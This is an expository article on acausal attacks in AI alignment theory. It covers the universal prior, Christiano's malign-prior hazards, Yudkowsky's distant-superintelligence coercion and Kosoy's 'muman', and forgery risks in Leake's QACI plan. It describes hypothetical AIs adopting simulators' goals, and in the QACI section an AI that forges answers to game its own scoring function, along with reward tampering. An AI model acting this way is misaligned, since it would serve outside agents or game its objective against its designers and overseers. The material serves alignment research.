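# Acausal attacks: how agents elsewhere could make a reasoning system mistake the wrong object for the intended one

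## Simplicity, probability and pointing at things with data

An acausal attack is an attempt by agents who have no causal contact with a reasoning system to steer it through what it infers about them, usually by simulating it or forging the data it relies on. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Some proposed designs use a pointer to specify what a system should value or predict. A pointer is a piece of data, such as a file or a stream of keystrokes, that the designers intend to pick out one object in the world. The system has to work out what produced the data, and if someone elsewhere has reproduced the same data, it may settle on the wrong source. Almost all the work on this problem is theoretical, and much of it appeared on research forums.

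How serious the problem is depends on how the system ranks rival explanations of its observations. Much of the literature models the system as an idealised reasoner that prefers explanations with short descriptions. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed this reasoner in 1964.

### Description length and the universal prior

The description length of a string x, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x. The program runs on some fixed universal machine, meaning a computer or programming language that can imitate any other. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record of a million coin tosses can print that record.

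Solomonoff's step was to turn length into probability. Imagine feeding the machine random bits, one coin toss per bit. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of L bits is 2^−L, and that number is the program's weight, so each extra bit halves it. (In the usual set-up no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.) The probability of a string is then the summed weight of all the programs that output it:

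m(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over every program p that outputs x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. This assignment is the universal prior. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with before seeing any evidence. To predict the next bit of a sequence, the reasoner takes the programs whose output begins with the data so far and compares the total weight of those that continue with a 1 to the total weight of those that continue with a 0.

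The shortest programs dominate the sum. By the coding theorem, m(x) is within constant factors of 2^−K(x). *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) applies this to a reasoner who has seen x and asks which program produced it. The probability of program p is 2^−|p| divided by m(x), and the chance that the program that produced x is k or more bits longer than the shortest one shrinks in proportion to 2^−k.

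Suppose two programs, of 100 and 110 bits, both output exactly the data the reasoner has seen. Since m(x) is the same for both, it cancels, and the odds are 2^−100 to 2^−110, which is 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the shorter program. The ten-bit difference is little more than one typed character takes up in a text file. If the difference were twenty bits, the odds would be more than a million to one.

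Evidence can overturn such a handicap, but only where the explanations disagree. If a 100-bit hypothesis treats the next ten observations as fair coin tosses, and a 110-bit hypothesis predicts all ten correctly and with certainty, the two end up equally probable. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg gives a general guarantee of this kind in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). It uses logarithmic loss, which is higher the less probability a predictor gave to what happened. On any sequence, a weighted mixture of predictors loses at most L bits more than a member that started with weight 2^−L. The guarantee doesn't help separate two programs that have output the same data so far, because their relative odds stay where they started however long the record is.

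### What the choice of machine changes

A program that is short in one language may be long in another. But any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has read an interpreter for them, so the invariance theorem says that description lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant c bits, whatever the string. A difference of c bits in length changes the probability by a factor of 2^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a bound of 4^c for the weights of hypotheses, because rescaling the weights to add up to one contributes a second factor of 2^c.

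That bound is finite but can be enormous. With c = 5 it is 1,024, enough to cancel the odds in the example above. With c = 100 it is about 10^60.

People who work with the theory disagree about how much the choice of universal machine matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory, which is to prove only what holds on every universal machine, treat probabilities as meaningful only up to a constant multiple, and regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant. This practice is sound for long-run prediction. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that when the universal prior predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the sequence's description length sets a ceiling on the number of mistakes, so changing the machine moves that ceiling only by a constant.

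The same thesis shows that nothing similar holds for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses the universal prior to choose actions. A bad choice of machine can have drastic consequences for it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a related result by Leike and Marcus Hutter, that any policy can be optimal on some universal machine.

Sterkenburg's objection concerns single strings. For two fixed machines, the description lengths per bit converge as a sequence grows. But if we choose the machines after fixing the string, the gap between the two lengths "can be literally anything". Most questions about acausal attacks resemble the second case, because they concern one reasoner with one finite record, and the dispute is over which of two explanations of that record is shorter.

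One reply is to agree on a machine in advance. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), the choice matters little as long as everyone uses the same reference machine and the other machines of interest have short interpreters on it. Leike had considered a similar test, which admits a machine only if it has a small compiler on some reference machine. He objected that this pushes the choice back to the reference machine, and he seems to be right. Agreement usefully makes two people's bit counts comparable, but it gives no reason to think that the agreed machine ranks explanations correctly. A claim that one hypothesis is thirty bits shorter than another is therefore relative to some ordinary-looking programming language, and nobody has measured its margin of error.

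### Whether any prior is universal

Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, however long they spend. Suppose someone tries to find m(x) by running every program, shortest first. Eventually a short program will run for a very long time without printing anything. It may never print, or it may print x later and become the largest single contributor to the sum. No general procedure can tell which. Adding up the weights of programs that print x as they finish gives a figure that rises towards m(x), but there is no way to know how far below m(x) it still is.

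Sterkenburg, writing in March 2026, traces the difficulty to an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. No computable predictor can converge on the right answers for every computable sequence, though we would like one that did. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence on which it fails to converge. At each step, we compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit, then write down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. This procedure is computable, so the sequence is too.

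Solomonoff's construction, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, widens the class of candidates to try to avoid this problem. It admits probability assignments that a computation can approach from below, even if no computation ever reaches them. It also lets the probabilities add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Some members of this wider class dominate all the others, meaning that they give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that another member gives it. The problem returns in prediction, because a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities and the ratio falls outside the class. A computation can still converge on the ratio, but a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one.

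Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and that every method anyone can run rests on restrictive assumptions about the world. He also doubts that simplicity matters as much as its admirers claim, because dominance guarantees convergence and the same priors can be described without mentioning program length. Solomonoff viewed the construction more favorably, calling it a "gold standard", an ideal for practical methods to approximate, for instance by capping the running time of programs.

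People disagree about what the mathematics is useful for, not about whether it is correct. On the sceptical reading, an argument about acausal attacks that relies on the universal prior applies to a real system only as far as the system's own assumptions resemble that prior, because no real system runs it.

### A world and a place in it

A reasoner receives its data as one particular stream, such as the input from one camera or keyboard. The laws of physics, run as a program, generate a whole history containing countless streams. If Bob sees red and Sally sees blue in the same world, the probability of that world is not enough to predict whether a reasoner in it will see red or blue. A program can output the reasoner's data without simulating a world if the bits are written into it directly, but then it is about as long as the data. A program that gets the data by simulating a world needs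 a description of that world and a rule, called the output channel, for reading the right string of bits out of it. If these two parts are separate pieces of code, their lengths add.

Hal Finney relied on this split in his *Summary of UDASSA*. UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", is a theory of how likely one is to be a given observer at a given moment. It gives more weight to observers with shorter descriptions. Finney strongly suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from two-part programs, in which one part creates a universe and the other selects the observer, because both parts can be small compared with a program that has the observer's whole experience written into it. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the shortest programs, which nobody can list. Some shorter program might use the same bits for both jobs,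 and then the lengths of the two parts could not simply be added.

Output channels can also work in different ways. One might specify a place, a time and a format for reading off voltages. Another might describe a type of object, search the world for matches, and take the seventeenth. The two methods favour different objects. If the search starts from landmarks, a computer next to a black hole could need a shorter description to locate than an identical computer in empty space, and would get more weight for that reason alone. This follows from applying the prior to observers, if we accept the split into world and channel and a channel of that type, though it seems a silly basis for a belief about where one is.

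Data alone never determine which object a pointer refers to. They rule out every combination of world and channel that yields a different string and leave the rest, weighted by description length. The remaining candidates are the intended file on the intended computer and any other place where the same bits occur, in this world or in another that the prior includes.

### The rule for copies

A million copies of an object don't necessarily have a million times the weight of a single original, but the difficulty of singling out each copy doesn't necessarily make their combined weight negligible either. An invented example shows why.

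If the laws of a world take 200 bits to specify and finding one particular recording device in it takes 30 more, the hypothesis that the data come from this device takes 230 bits and has a weight of 2^−230. A second world, whose laws also take 200 bits, might contain a million devices that all hold the same data. Thirty bits describe the type of device, but the program must also specify which of the million to read, which takes about 20 more bits because a million is about 2^20. Each of these devices therefore takes about 250 bits to describe and has about a millionth of the first device's weight.

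But the prior sums over every program that outputs the data, and all million of these programs do. Their total weight is 2^20 × 2^−250 = 2^−230. Summing recovers the 20 bits, so the copies together have as much weight as the one easily described original.

With this kind of channel, sheer numbers bring no further gain. A trillion copies need an index of about 40 bits each, and the total comes out the same. Giving copy number one an especially short name does not help either, because the other copies must then take longer names, and the total cannot exceed the weight of the world together with the description of the type. (The figures assume that the program can find out how many copies there are by inspecting the world. If it has to state the number, that costs extra.)

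If the output channel uses coordinates instead, the address of a spot in space and time takes the same number of bits whether or not similar objects exist elsewhere. Each new copy at an address of comparable length therefore adds its full weight to the sum, so Finney's remark that "copies count" holds straightforwardly, and twice as many copies have about twice the weight. Anyone who argues from the number of copies has to say which kind of output channel they mean.

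### Influence without contact

Acausal influence works through one agent's model of another, so unlike ordinary influence, it doesn't require anything, such as a letter or a bribe, to pass between them.

Suppose Anna and Ben are in sealed rooms, each with a complete description of how the other thinks. Anna must choose between two boxes, and what she finds in her box depends on a decision by Ben that she cannot observe. She uses her description of Ben to work out what he would decide, and chooses accordingly. Ben knows she will do this, so if he wants her to take the left box, he can choose whatever makes that box better for her, and Anna, reasoning correctly about him, will take it. His decision affects her choice even though he sends her nothing, because she has reproduced his reasoning in her own head.

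Ben can influence Anna only if she models him accurately enough to capture his actual decision, he can work out that she is doing so and how she will use the result, and she acts on that result. If Anna picks a box by tossing a coin, Ben has no influence on her choice.

A reasoner with the universal prior meets the first condition without intending to. The prior gives some weight to every program, including those that simulate worlds where agents evolve and choose what to write in places an output channel might read. What those agents would write is part of the programs' output, so it affects the reasoner's predictions according to the programs' weight. Paul Christiano argues from this that the universal prior is malign, and *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* revisits his argument. Any one such program will usually have very little weight, and an agent that wanted to exploit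 that weight would still have to work out, from inside its own world, who might be reasoning about it and which bits they were trying to predict.

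## What an acausal attack is and how a specification comes to refer to the wrong thing

An agent in that position has most to gain from a reasoner that uses its explanation of some data to settle what to value. Suppose the designers of an AI give it the goal "do what the author of these messages wants" and supply a file of messages that Maria typed at her desk. The file is the pointer. The system has no other access to Maria, so it has to find her by inference:

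1. It considers hypotheses that would produce the messages, each made up of a world and a place in that world.
2. It weighs these hypotheses by its own standard, such as description length.
3. It reads off from the best hypothesis what sits at the place where the messages come from.
4. It adopts the wishes of whatever it has found there.

None of these steps depends on what the designers meant, so the system can carry out all four correctly and still end up with something other than Maria. This error is called mislocation. It can happen by accident, or it can result from an acausal attack, in which agents with no causal contact with the system arrange for their own object to rank highest in step 2.

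Mislocation is the main way for an acausal attack to succeed, but not the only one. Even when every pointer refers to the right thing, the attacking agents can steer the system if what it infers about them leads it to expect a reward for some action.

How much an attacker gains depends on how the system treats hypotheses other than the most probable one. A system that acts only on the best explanation ignores the forger when Maria has 60% of the weight and the forger has 40%, but it acts entirely on the forger's preferences if Maria's share falls to 45% and the forger's rises to 55%. A system that averages over its hypotheses shifts more gradually, but a forger with very strong preferences can exploit the averaging. With 1% of the weight and preferences expressed in numbers a thousand times larger than Maria's, the forger wins most disagreements unless the designers have put both sets of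 preferences on a common scale.

The definition doesn't require the system to believe anything false. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives a reason to doubt that "attack" is the right word. If a sound reasoner takes seriously that it may be in a simulation whose operators will interfere, perhaps we should too. The author held this view for some time and has since moved partly towards Christiano's. Either way, a designer who meant Maria and got someone else has a problem, because mislocation means that the system settles on a different object from the one its designers had in mind.

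### Christiano's hazards

The problem came up early in attempts to specify a human being mathematically. One way to do this is to record some of what a person does and define the person as the shortest program that outputs the record. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, December 2011) lists ways this could go wrong.

One hazard arises even without other agents. If the universe is deterministic and has simple laws, the shortest program for the record may simulate the whole universe and read the person's behaviour out of it. The specification then does not isolate the person. This matters if the designers want to know how she would answer a question that nobody asked her. The simulated history contains only the questions that people did ask, so the designers could not input a new one as they could with a program that modelled only her.

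Suppose that an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person and the experiment that produces the record. This agent can work out what she will say by running the experiment, in a way that she cannot predict. If it can also alter her surroundings, it controls the results without her noticing. It could leave her first thousand answers unchanged and alter the next one, which the designers will rely on. A description that fits the thousand answers perfectly would also include the changed answer.

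The person herself could also be the source of the trouble. Timeless decision theory, or TDT, is a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky on which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of every accurate model of itself. A subject who reasons in this way may realise that others are trying to understand her behaviour, and shape her output to influence what they learn. (A machine-written abstract of the post in one online bibliography expands TDT as "temporally deep architecture", which is almost certainly a slip.)

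Of these hazards, only interference by a simulator is an acausal attack, because the universe-sized program needs no attacker and the scheming subject is the object the designers meant. According to the same abstract, a different complexity measure or a more specific model of computation might remove one hazard or another, but the problems do not appear easy to solve in general. That was a judgement about the repairs considered at the time, not a proof that no repair could work. Nobody has measured the description lengths that determine whether a simulator would ever provide the shortest description of a real person's record.

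### A goal defined by one person's reflection

Four months later, Christiano proposed a goal that itself relied on a mathematically specified person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the name indirect normativity for a family of approaches that specify an AI's values "by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions" (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano set out to make one version precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012).

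*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) outlines the proposal as Bostrom later retold it. The designers make a mathematical model of a single human brain and specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is, is then whatever function the brain comes up with. Like "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", this definition fixes an answer without giving anyone a practical way to compute it. The AI would reason about how the reflection would probably turn out and act on its best estimate, without having to run the simulation.

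As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

Nobody can write out a model of a brain by hand, so an obvious method is to collect recordings of a person and define the brain as the simplest program that fits them. This method has all the hazards described in the 2011 post, with much more at stake. In the earlier case, an attacker who supplied the best explanation of the recordings could change an answer. Here the attacker would replace the person in the definition, and the AI would permanently pursue whatever the attacker's centuries of reflection produced.

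*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a different objection to the proposal, which is that any decision about what to include in the model of the brain is also an ethical decision. For example, the designers might leave out hunger because hungry people tend to be less charitable, but human empathy may depend partly on the capacity to go hungry. A mistake of this kind makes the model of the intended person less accurate. Improving the model's accuracy would not correct mislocation, because the model could already be a perfect model of someone else.

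### The programmers who caused the keystrokes

The attack had been discussed for some years by then. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that a friendly AI might use simulations to manipulate what an unfriendly AI believed about its surroundings. Yudkowsky (2016) described a more general version in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* and credited Christiano with noticing that it was a security problem. Christiano declined to have the attack named after him. In the page's discussion on the wiki Arbital, he wrote that the attack had been clear to many people before him, and that he sympathised with AI researchers who saw such problems as a distraction while more ordinary failures remained unsolved.

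Yudkowsky's target is a type of AI design called DWIM ("do what I mean"). Such an AI senses keystrokes, identifies the programmers as their cause, builds a model of the programmers, and pursues what the modelled programmers really wanted. The attack is on what the AI takes "the programmers who caused these keystrokes" to refer to.

A distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs that a real AI cannot tell apart from itself. If the real AI decides that it is probably one of the simulated ones, it will also conclude that the simulator is the most likely cause of the keystrokes it receives. The simulator can choose what else is true of the simulated world, including who the programmers are and what they want.

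The local AI does the damage itself, by reasoning about what a distant superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which he expects the attack to work by default:

- The AI reasons about the causes of what it senses, for instance by naturalised induction, which treats the reasoner as a part of the world it is reasoning about.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens in its part of the universe, and to use logical decision theories. These are theories, such as TDT, on which an agent takes into account that its choices are correlated with other agents' models of those choices.
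- Its goals can change when its beliefs about its environment change.

The attack fails if any one of these is missing. An AI that never thinks about distant superintelligences gives them no influence over it, and an AI whose goals do not depend on the cause of its keystrokes can believe it is in a simulation without changing its goals.

An attacker has a motive to simulate many young AIs because the resources this takes may be tiny compared with everything the real AI could go on to control. The attacker would prefer to make the AI expect the simulations without running them. But an AI with a good enough model of the attacker would realize they weren't being run, so the attacker might have to run them.

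The AI's probability of being the original depends on how it weights the copies. If it gives equal weight to a million simulated copies and one original, that probability is about one in a million. Christiano objected on Arbital that such a uniform prior over observers "constitutes a critical learning failure". AIXI does not reason this way, because its prior also includes predictors that do not follow the simulation argument, some of them quite simple. By the rule for copies, an attacker may also gain nothing from making many copies if the prior is based on description length, and needs instead to be easy to describe.

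Another comment on the page separates two levels of danger. In the weak case, the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and people limit the damage by correcting them. Even that is hard, because the errors could occur in every prediction system at once and persist until a human intervened. In the strong case, the AI is, say, 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and it could make tens of thousands of errors. The comment calls this a failure of learning, arguing that an AI that has wrongly predicted a simulation a hundred times should have generalized from those errors.

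Sterkenburg's guarantee about mixtures of predictors supports this. If a predictor that rejects simulations starts with a weight of one in 100,000 and always predicts the truth with certainty, it loses no bits, and the mixture can lose at most 16.6, because 100,000 is about 2^16.6. The mixture loses more than one bit each time it gives the truth a probability below one half, so this can happen at most 16 times.

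But this protection depends on the AI finding out that it was wrong. If it mispredicts tomorrow's keystrokes, it will see the error when they arrive. If the simulator reproduces the keystrokes exactly, however, they can't reveal a mistake about who typed them. An AI could therefore predict its inputs almost perfectly and remain permanently mistaken about whose wishes it is carrying out.

Yudkowsky recommended keeping any AI that isn't fully autonomous from thinking about distant superintelligences. He also advised caution about designs in which a belief about the environment is enough to cause a catastrophe, without a check based on something the AI senses directly. A switch that the programmers can press is one such check, because the signal arrives whatever the AI believes about where it came from. A commenter on Arbital replied that it is futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering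 scenarios that humans can already imagine, but was optimistic about simpler ways of preventing the harm.

### A human-looking thing with the simulator's values

In Yudkowsky's case, the AI has to work out who sent some data. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, gave an example in which the attack also exploits uncertainty about what the sender wants. The AI in her example learns its values by inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. Its designers have it watch a human and intend it to adopt that human's values.

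A superintelligence elsewhere, Mu, has a strong incentive to simulate this AI. The AI considers two explanations of what it sees. In the first, it is watching a human who acts on human values. In the second, it is inside Mu's simulation, watching what Kosoy called a "muman", which has Mu's values and pretends to be human in order to take over the learning process.

While the AI is learning, the muman does whatever the human would do. It makes the same breakfast and keeps the same promises, so further observation doesn't help the AI tell them apart. If the AI gives more weight to the second explanation, it concludes that the figure's behaviour expresses Mu's values and adopts those values.

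Mu gains nothing much from corrupting an AI that it is already simulating. It gains because an AI in the unsimulated world has the same evidence and reasons in the same way. That AI is watching a real human, in a place that Mu has never touched, and it reaches the same conclusion and starts to work for Mu. (An AI that already knew its values could decide to act as if nobody were simulating it, but this one is still trying to find out what its values are.)

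The gap that Mu exploits would exist without Mu. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong studied the case in which the observer doesn't know how rational the observed agent is. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Both readings fit the behaviour, and a preference for simple explanations is not enough to settle which is right. An ordinary learner could therefore get a person's values wrong without any adversary, and Mu adds a story in which the wrong reading serves Mu.

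Kosoy thought the problem extended beyond exotic designs that run the universal prior. Any realistic AI has to model an environment much more complicated than itself. It can't emulate that environment directly, so it has to reason abstractly about what might be producing its observations. Kosoy argued that if the AI finds a compelling reason to think Mu is simulating it, acting on that is rational, as it would be for a human. This account of how AI systems must reason is plausible. The argument's weak point is the condition that the AI finds such a reason. It would need a reason to expect this particular simulator, with these values, and no one has shown that a real system would find one.

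### Four neighbouring problems

Acausal attacks are easy to confuse with four other ways in which an AI might come to do something its designers did not want.

| Problem | What someone manipulates | How the influence reaches the system |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal attack | What the system's data refer to, or what it predicts from them | The system reasons about agents elsewhere |
| Reward tampering | The reward signal | The system interferes with its own sensors or reward mechanism |
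| Data poisoning | The training data | Someone alters what the system learns from |
| Acausal trade | The system's choice, by means of a benefit | Each party models the other |
| Acausal extortion | The system's choice, by means of a threat | The target models whoever is making the threat |

**Reward tampering.** A cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows no dirt could cover the camera. Nobody has misled the robot about what the signal is; it has just found an easy way to produce it. Designers can try to prevent this by defining the goal over the robot's model of the room, so that covering the camera gains it nothing. But the goal then depends on an inference about what lies behind the camera image, which is the kind of inference an acausal attacker tries to manipulate, so a defence against tampering can make the robot vulnerable to mislocation.

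A borderline case is an AI whose only goal is a high number on a particular wire. It comes to believe that a simulator controls the wire and will reward obedience with a high number. Nobody has tampered with the wire, and the goal refers to it correctly. The AI still obeys an outside agent, because that agent now controls its prediction of what the wire will carry. This is an acausal attack without mislocation. It also shows a limit of Yudkowsky's switch, which settles what the AI has sensed so far but not what it expects to sense next.

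In data poisoning, an attacker slips false messages into Maria's file, and a careful audit might find them. In an acausal attack, Maria can have typed every message in the file. The error is in the system's conclusion about where the file came from, so auditing the file won't reveal it.

The wrong object can be the result of either a causal or an acausal attack, and the difference is small when the attacker lives in the same world as the system. Suppose that someone forges a copy of Maria's file and locks it in a vault. If the system ever reads the copy, the forger's influence is causal. If it never reads the copy and only infers that someone would probably have made one, the forger influences it in the same way as a superintelligence in another universe would. An attack is acausal when the attacker's actions change nothing that the system receives, regardless of the physical distance between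 them.

In acausal trade, two agents who cannot communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Both know what they want and expect to get more of it. An AI that made such a bargain might disappoint its designers, but it would still be pursuing the goal it had before.

Nelson's friendly AI could be offering a trade or carrying out an acausal attack, and the simulations could be the same in both cases. The difference is whether the unfriendly AI's goals depend on its beliefs about its origin. If the simulations convince the unfriendly AI that sparing humanity will earn it something it already wants, the friendly AI is offering a trade, though one that depends on the unfriendly AI's uncertainty about where it is. If the unfriendly AI takes its goals from whoever built it, and the simulations lead it to identify the wrong builder, it is the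 victim of an acausal attack.

In **acausal extortion**, an agent commits to harming something the target values unless the target complies, and the target learns of the threat by working out what the agent would do. The threat works only while the target still cares about what is threatened, so the target's values must stay unchanged. An attacker who had changed what the target's goal refers to would not need threats.

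*An argument against indirect normativity* connects extortion to Christiano's 2012 proposal. The author announced a new objection, which Christiano agreed was serious, but withheld the details because the forum LessWrong had banned discussion of "basilisks", scenarios in which an AI threatens people who have merely thought about it. One reply argued that a remote attacker could use blackmail to take over any AI with a logical decision theory, unless its designers had found a stable way for it to refuse, which nobody yet knew how to describe. An AI with a more conventional decision theory would also be vulnerable if it met agents who could make credible commitments.

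Combining the two ideas gives a case that is hard to classify. Suppose the pointer works, and the AI correctly identifies the person whose reflection defines its goal. During her centuries of thought, she works out that some distant agent will do terrible things unless she writes its demands into the utility function, and she gives in. This is extortion because the attacker has manipulated her choice, but from outside it looks like mislocation because the AI ends up pursuing the attacker's goal. Choosing a person who would refuse to bargain until she understood the subject might help, but a better pointer would not.

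Another participant in the same discussion doubted that blackmail is distinct from bargaining, since the boundary between them is hard to define. On this view, blackmail is mostly the experience of bargaining badly against a stronger opponent, and the remedy is to learn to bargain well and to avoid strong opponents until then.

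## Why simple or guessable data makes a poor pointer

Maria's messages were data that the designers happened to have. They could instead create a file solely to serve as a pointer, and fill it with something that nobody is likely to produce anywhere else. Tamsin Leake, of the alignment organisation Orthogonal, built a proposal called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) around such a file. Leake explained it in 2023 in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, and Leake and Julia Persson wrote out the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

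An AI given the QACI goal, like one given Christiano's 2012 goal, would pursue whatever a person would settle on after very long reflection. QACI requires only a way to find one week of the person's life, not a mathematical model of her brain.

### The question, the answer and the week between them

Suppose Maria is the person whose judgement the AI should follow. QACI then works like this:

1. Maria's computer generates a file of random bits, several gigabytes long. This is the question file, although it doesn't yet ask anything.
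2. Maria opens it immediately. It will almost certainly contain noise. If it contained a readable question, she would think about it for about a week and save her reply in a second file, the answer file.
3. When the week is over, the designers launch the AI.
4. The AI's goal covers every candidate world. In each one, the definition locates the question file and the AI, and requires that the AI come later.
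5. The definition replaces the random bits with a real question, such as a request for a good way to score actions, padded to the same length. History then runs on from that altered moment.
6. The definition locates the answer file in the altered history and reads it as a piece of mathematics. The result is a function that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1, and the AI picks the action that it expects to score highest.

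As with Christiano's goal, the AI only has to make good guesses about the result of the calculation in steps 4 to 6, not carry it out. It outputs a single action and halts. Leake expects that action to be the launch of a better AI.

One hazard on Christiano's 2011 list is that a simulated history has no place for a new question. The replacement in step 5 deals with this hazard. QACI accepts a location for the file only if it comes with a way of rewriting the file, which gives the new question a place.

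Maria doesn't have to finish in a week. Her answer can be an expression that poses a new question to another run of the same week and passes along her notes. Each run starts from the same moment with different text in the file. A long chain of runs gives her as much time as she needs, and a network of them gives her some protection against accidents, such as a truck hitting her during one run.

If the definition picks out the wrong copy of the file, the AI takes its scoring function from whatever follows that copy.

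### Finding a file in a world

Leake introduces the method with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Suppose the file is the four bits 1011. A program f takes the whole grid at one instant and reads the four cells at some position. If they are 1011, f has found the file there. It also returns the rest of the grid, which Leake calls τ. A second program, g, takes τ and any four bits and reassembles the grid. Given 1011, it restores the original, and given 0000, it produces a grid that differs only in those four cells. Together, the two programs specify where the file is and how to change it.

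The 2023 formalization applies the same idea to a universe. A location γ is a rule that turns any replacement file b′ into the state of the world that would contain it. Its weight is

weight(γ) = the sum, over pairs (f, g), of K(f, g | ξ) × δ(ω) × the average over b′ of S(ω, γ(b′)) / T(b′)

where b is the real file and ω is a state of the world that contains it, so that f(ω) = (b, τ). A pair counts only if γ(b′) = g(b′, τ) and f(γ(b′)) = (b′, τ) for every b′ of the same length as b. In other words, f has to find whatever g puts in.

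- K is larger for simpler programs. The symbol ξ stands for information that several locations can share, such as how to read one laptop's memory out of the laws of physics, and a hypothesis pays for this information only once.
- δ(ω) is the weight of the world-state. It falls with the square of the number of computing steps since some starting point. For each pair of programs, only the states with the highest weight count, which in practice means the earliest ones that contain the file.
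- S measures how much of their past the original and altered states share. A pair of programs that could change the file only by rewriting the previous century would score badly.
- T is the combined running time of the two programs.

The answer file needs something more, because nobody knows in advance what it will contain. The definition accepts any suitable string that follows the question and gives the most weight to strings that are easy to find. Without a further condition it would tend to return junk. Leake and Persson therefore require the answer to carry a tag:

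Sign(π, q′) = H(π ‖ q′) ‖ π

Here π is what Maria wrote, q′ is the question she received, ‖ joins two strings, and H turns any string into a long tag of fixed length. People must be able to compute H, but doing so must take more computing resources than the AI or the programs f and g have. One suggestion is to choose an H that requires a quantum computer and confine the AI to ordinary ones.

Leake and Persson call the tag a signature, a name that may suggest more protection than the tag gives. An ordinary digital signature depends on a secret key, but H uses no secret, so anyone with a good enough computer can tag any answer to any question. The tag keeps strings that arise by chance from passing as answers, but it would not stop a civilisation at least as well equipped as ours.

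The dialogue specifies a question file of several gigabytes of random data that are "unique enough". The formalization leaves the file's length open and requires only that the question and answer be equally long, with the tag taking up part of the answer. Neither work includes a calculation of how long the file would have to be.

Leake and Persson also add two large files, μ1 and μ2, which they call observations. These might hold the AI's code, a full explanation of QACI, a copy of a language model, and large parts of the internet, including Wikipedia. The designers create μ1 before the question file, and μ2 after it but before the launch. The second observation must lie in the question's future more than the question lies in the observation's. This condition is written F(q, μ2) > F(μ2, q), where q is the question file and F(x, y) is the weight of y's world-state in the future of x's.

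### Accidents and adversaries

Leake distinguishes two ways this can locate the wrong thing. A naive mislocation is accidental. Either the right bits turn up in the wrong place, or a pair of programs finds the file but garbles the world when changing the file. In an adversarial mislocation, an agent arranges matter so that as much weight as possible falls on files it controls.

Leake hopes that naive mislocations will not matter much. The AI combines the scoring functions from all candidate locations, and the wrong ones should not consistently favour any particular actions, so the right one should stand out from the noise. This is plausible, but the way the formalization weights answers gives some reason to doubt it. For each location of the question, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the answers so that they add up to one, because they don't want to penalise an answer for being hard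 to find. A misplaced question whose only answers are junk therefore still keeps its full weight in the combination. Some junk would be harmless, such as a function that gives every action the same score, but nobody has estimated how much of the junk would be harmless.

Leake names two main kinds of adversary. The first is distant alien superintelligences, which would like to control whatever the AI goes on to control. The second is an AI on Earth, either a hostile one that somebody else built or the QACI system itself. An AI that wants an easy high score could fill its future with forged answers saying that the scoring function gives full marks for doing nothing, each designed to be as easy to locate as possible.

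The AI can influence the definition even though it is a fixed piece of mathematics. The mathematics includes the history of the AI's own world, and that history includes the AI's actions. If the AI would fill galaxies with forgeries, then the history contains forgeries, and the AI can work this out before it acts.

Every scoring function runs from 0 to 1, so a forger cannot win by using enormous numbers, but it can still win by giving actions scores at the ends of that range. Suppose Maria's function has 94% of the weight and gives one action 0.55 and another 0.50, while a forger's function has 6% and gives them 0 and 1. In the average, Maria's preference puts the first action ahead by 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.047, but the forger's puts the second ahead by 0.06, so the second action wins. Leake suggests replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule designed to resist threats, and lists the treatment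 of extreme scores as an open problem.

### How many guesses a forgery takes

Leake doesn't calculate how hard it would be to forge a random file by guessing. One guess at n random bits is right with probability 2^−n, so N independent guesses give about N / 2^n matches on average.

A 40-bit file is about as long as five typed characters. There are roughly 1.1 × 10^12 such files, so a forger who makes 10^15 guesses can expect about 900 matches, and could guarantee a match by writing out every possible file. At 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, there are about 10^301 possible files. Even 10^100 guesses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, would give about 10^−201 matches on average. Each further bit doubles the number of guesses a forger needs, and a one-gigabyte file has eight billion bits.

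These figures hold only if the bits are truly random, because a file's protection depends on the number of equally likely possibilities, however large the file is on disk. A gigabyte of the binary digits of π looks like noise, but a very short program prints it, and a forger who thinks of π needs only one guess. If a computer stretches a 40-bit seed into a gigabyte of output by a known method, there are only 2^40 possible files.

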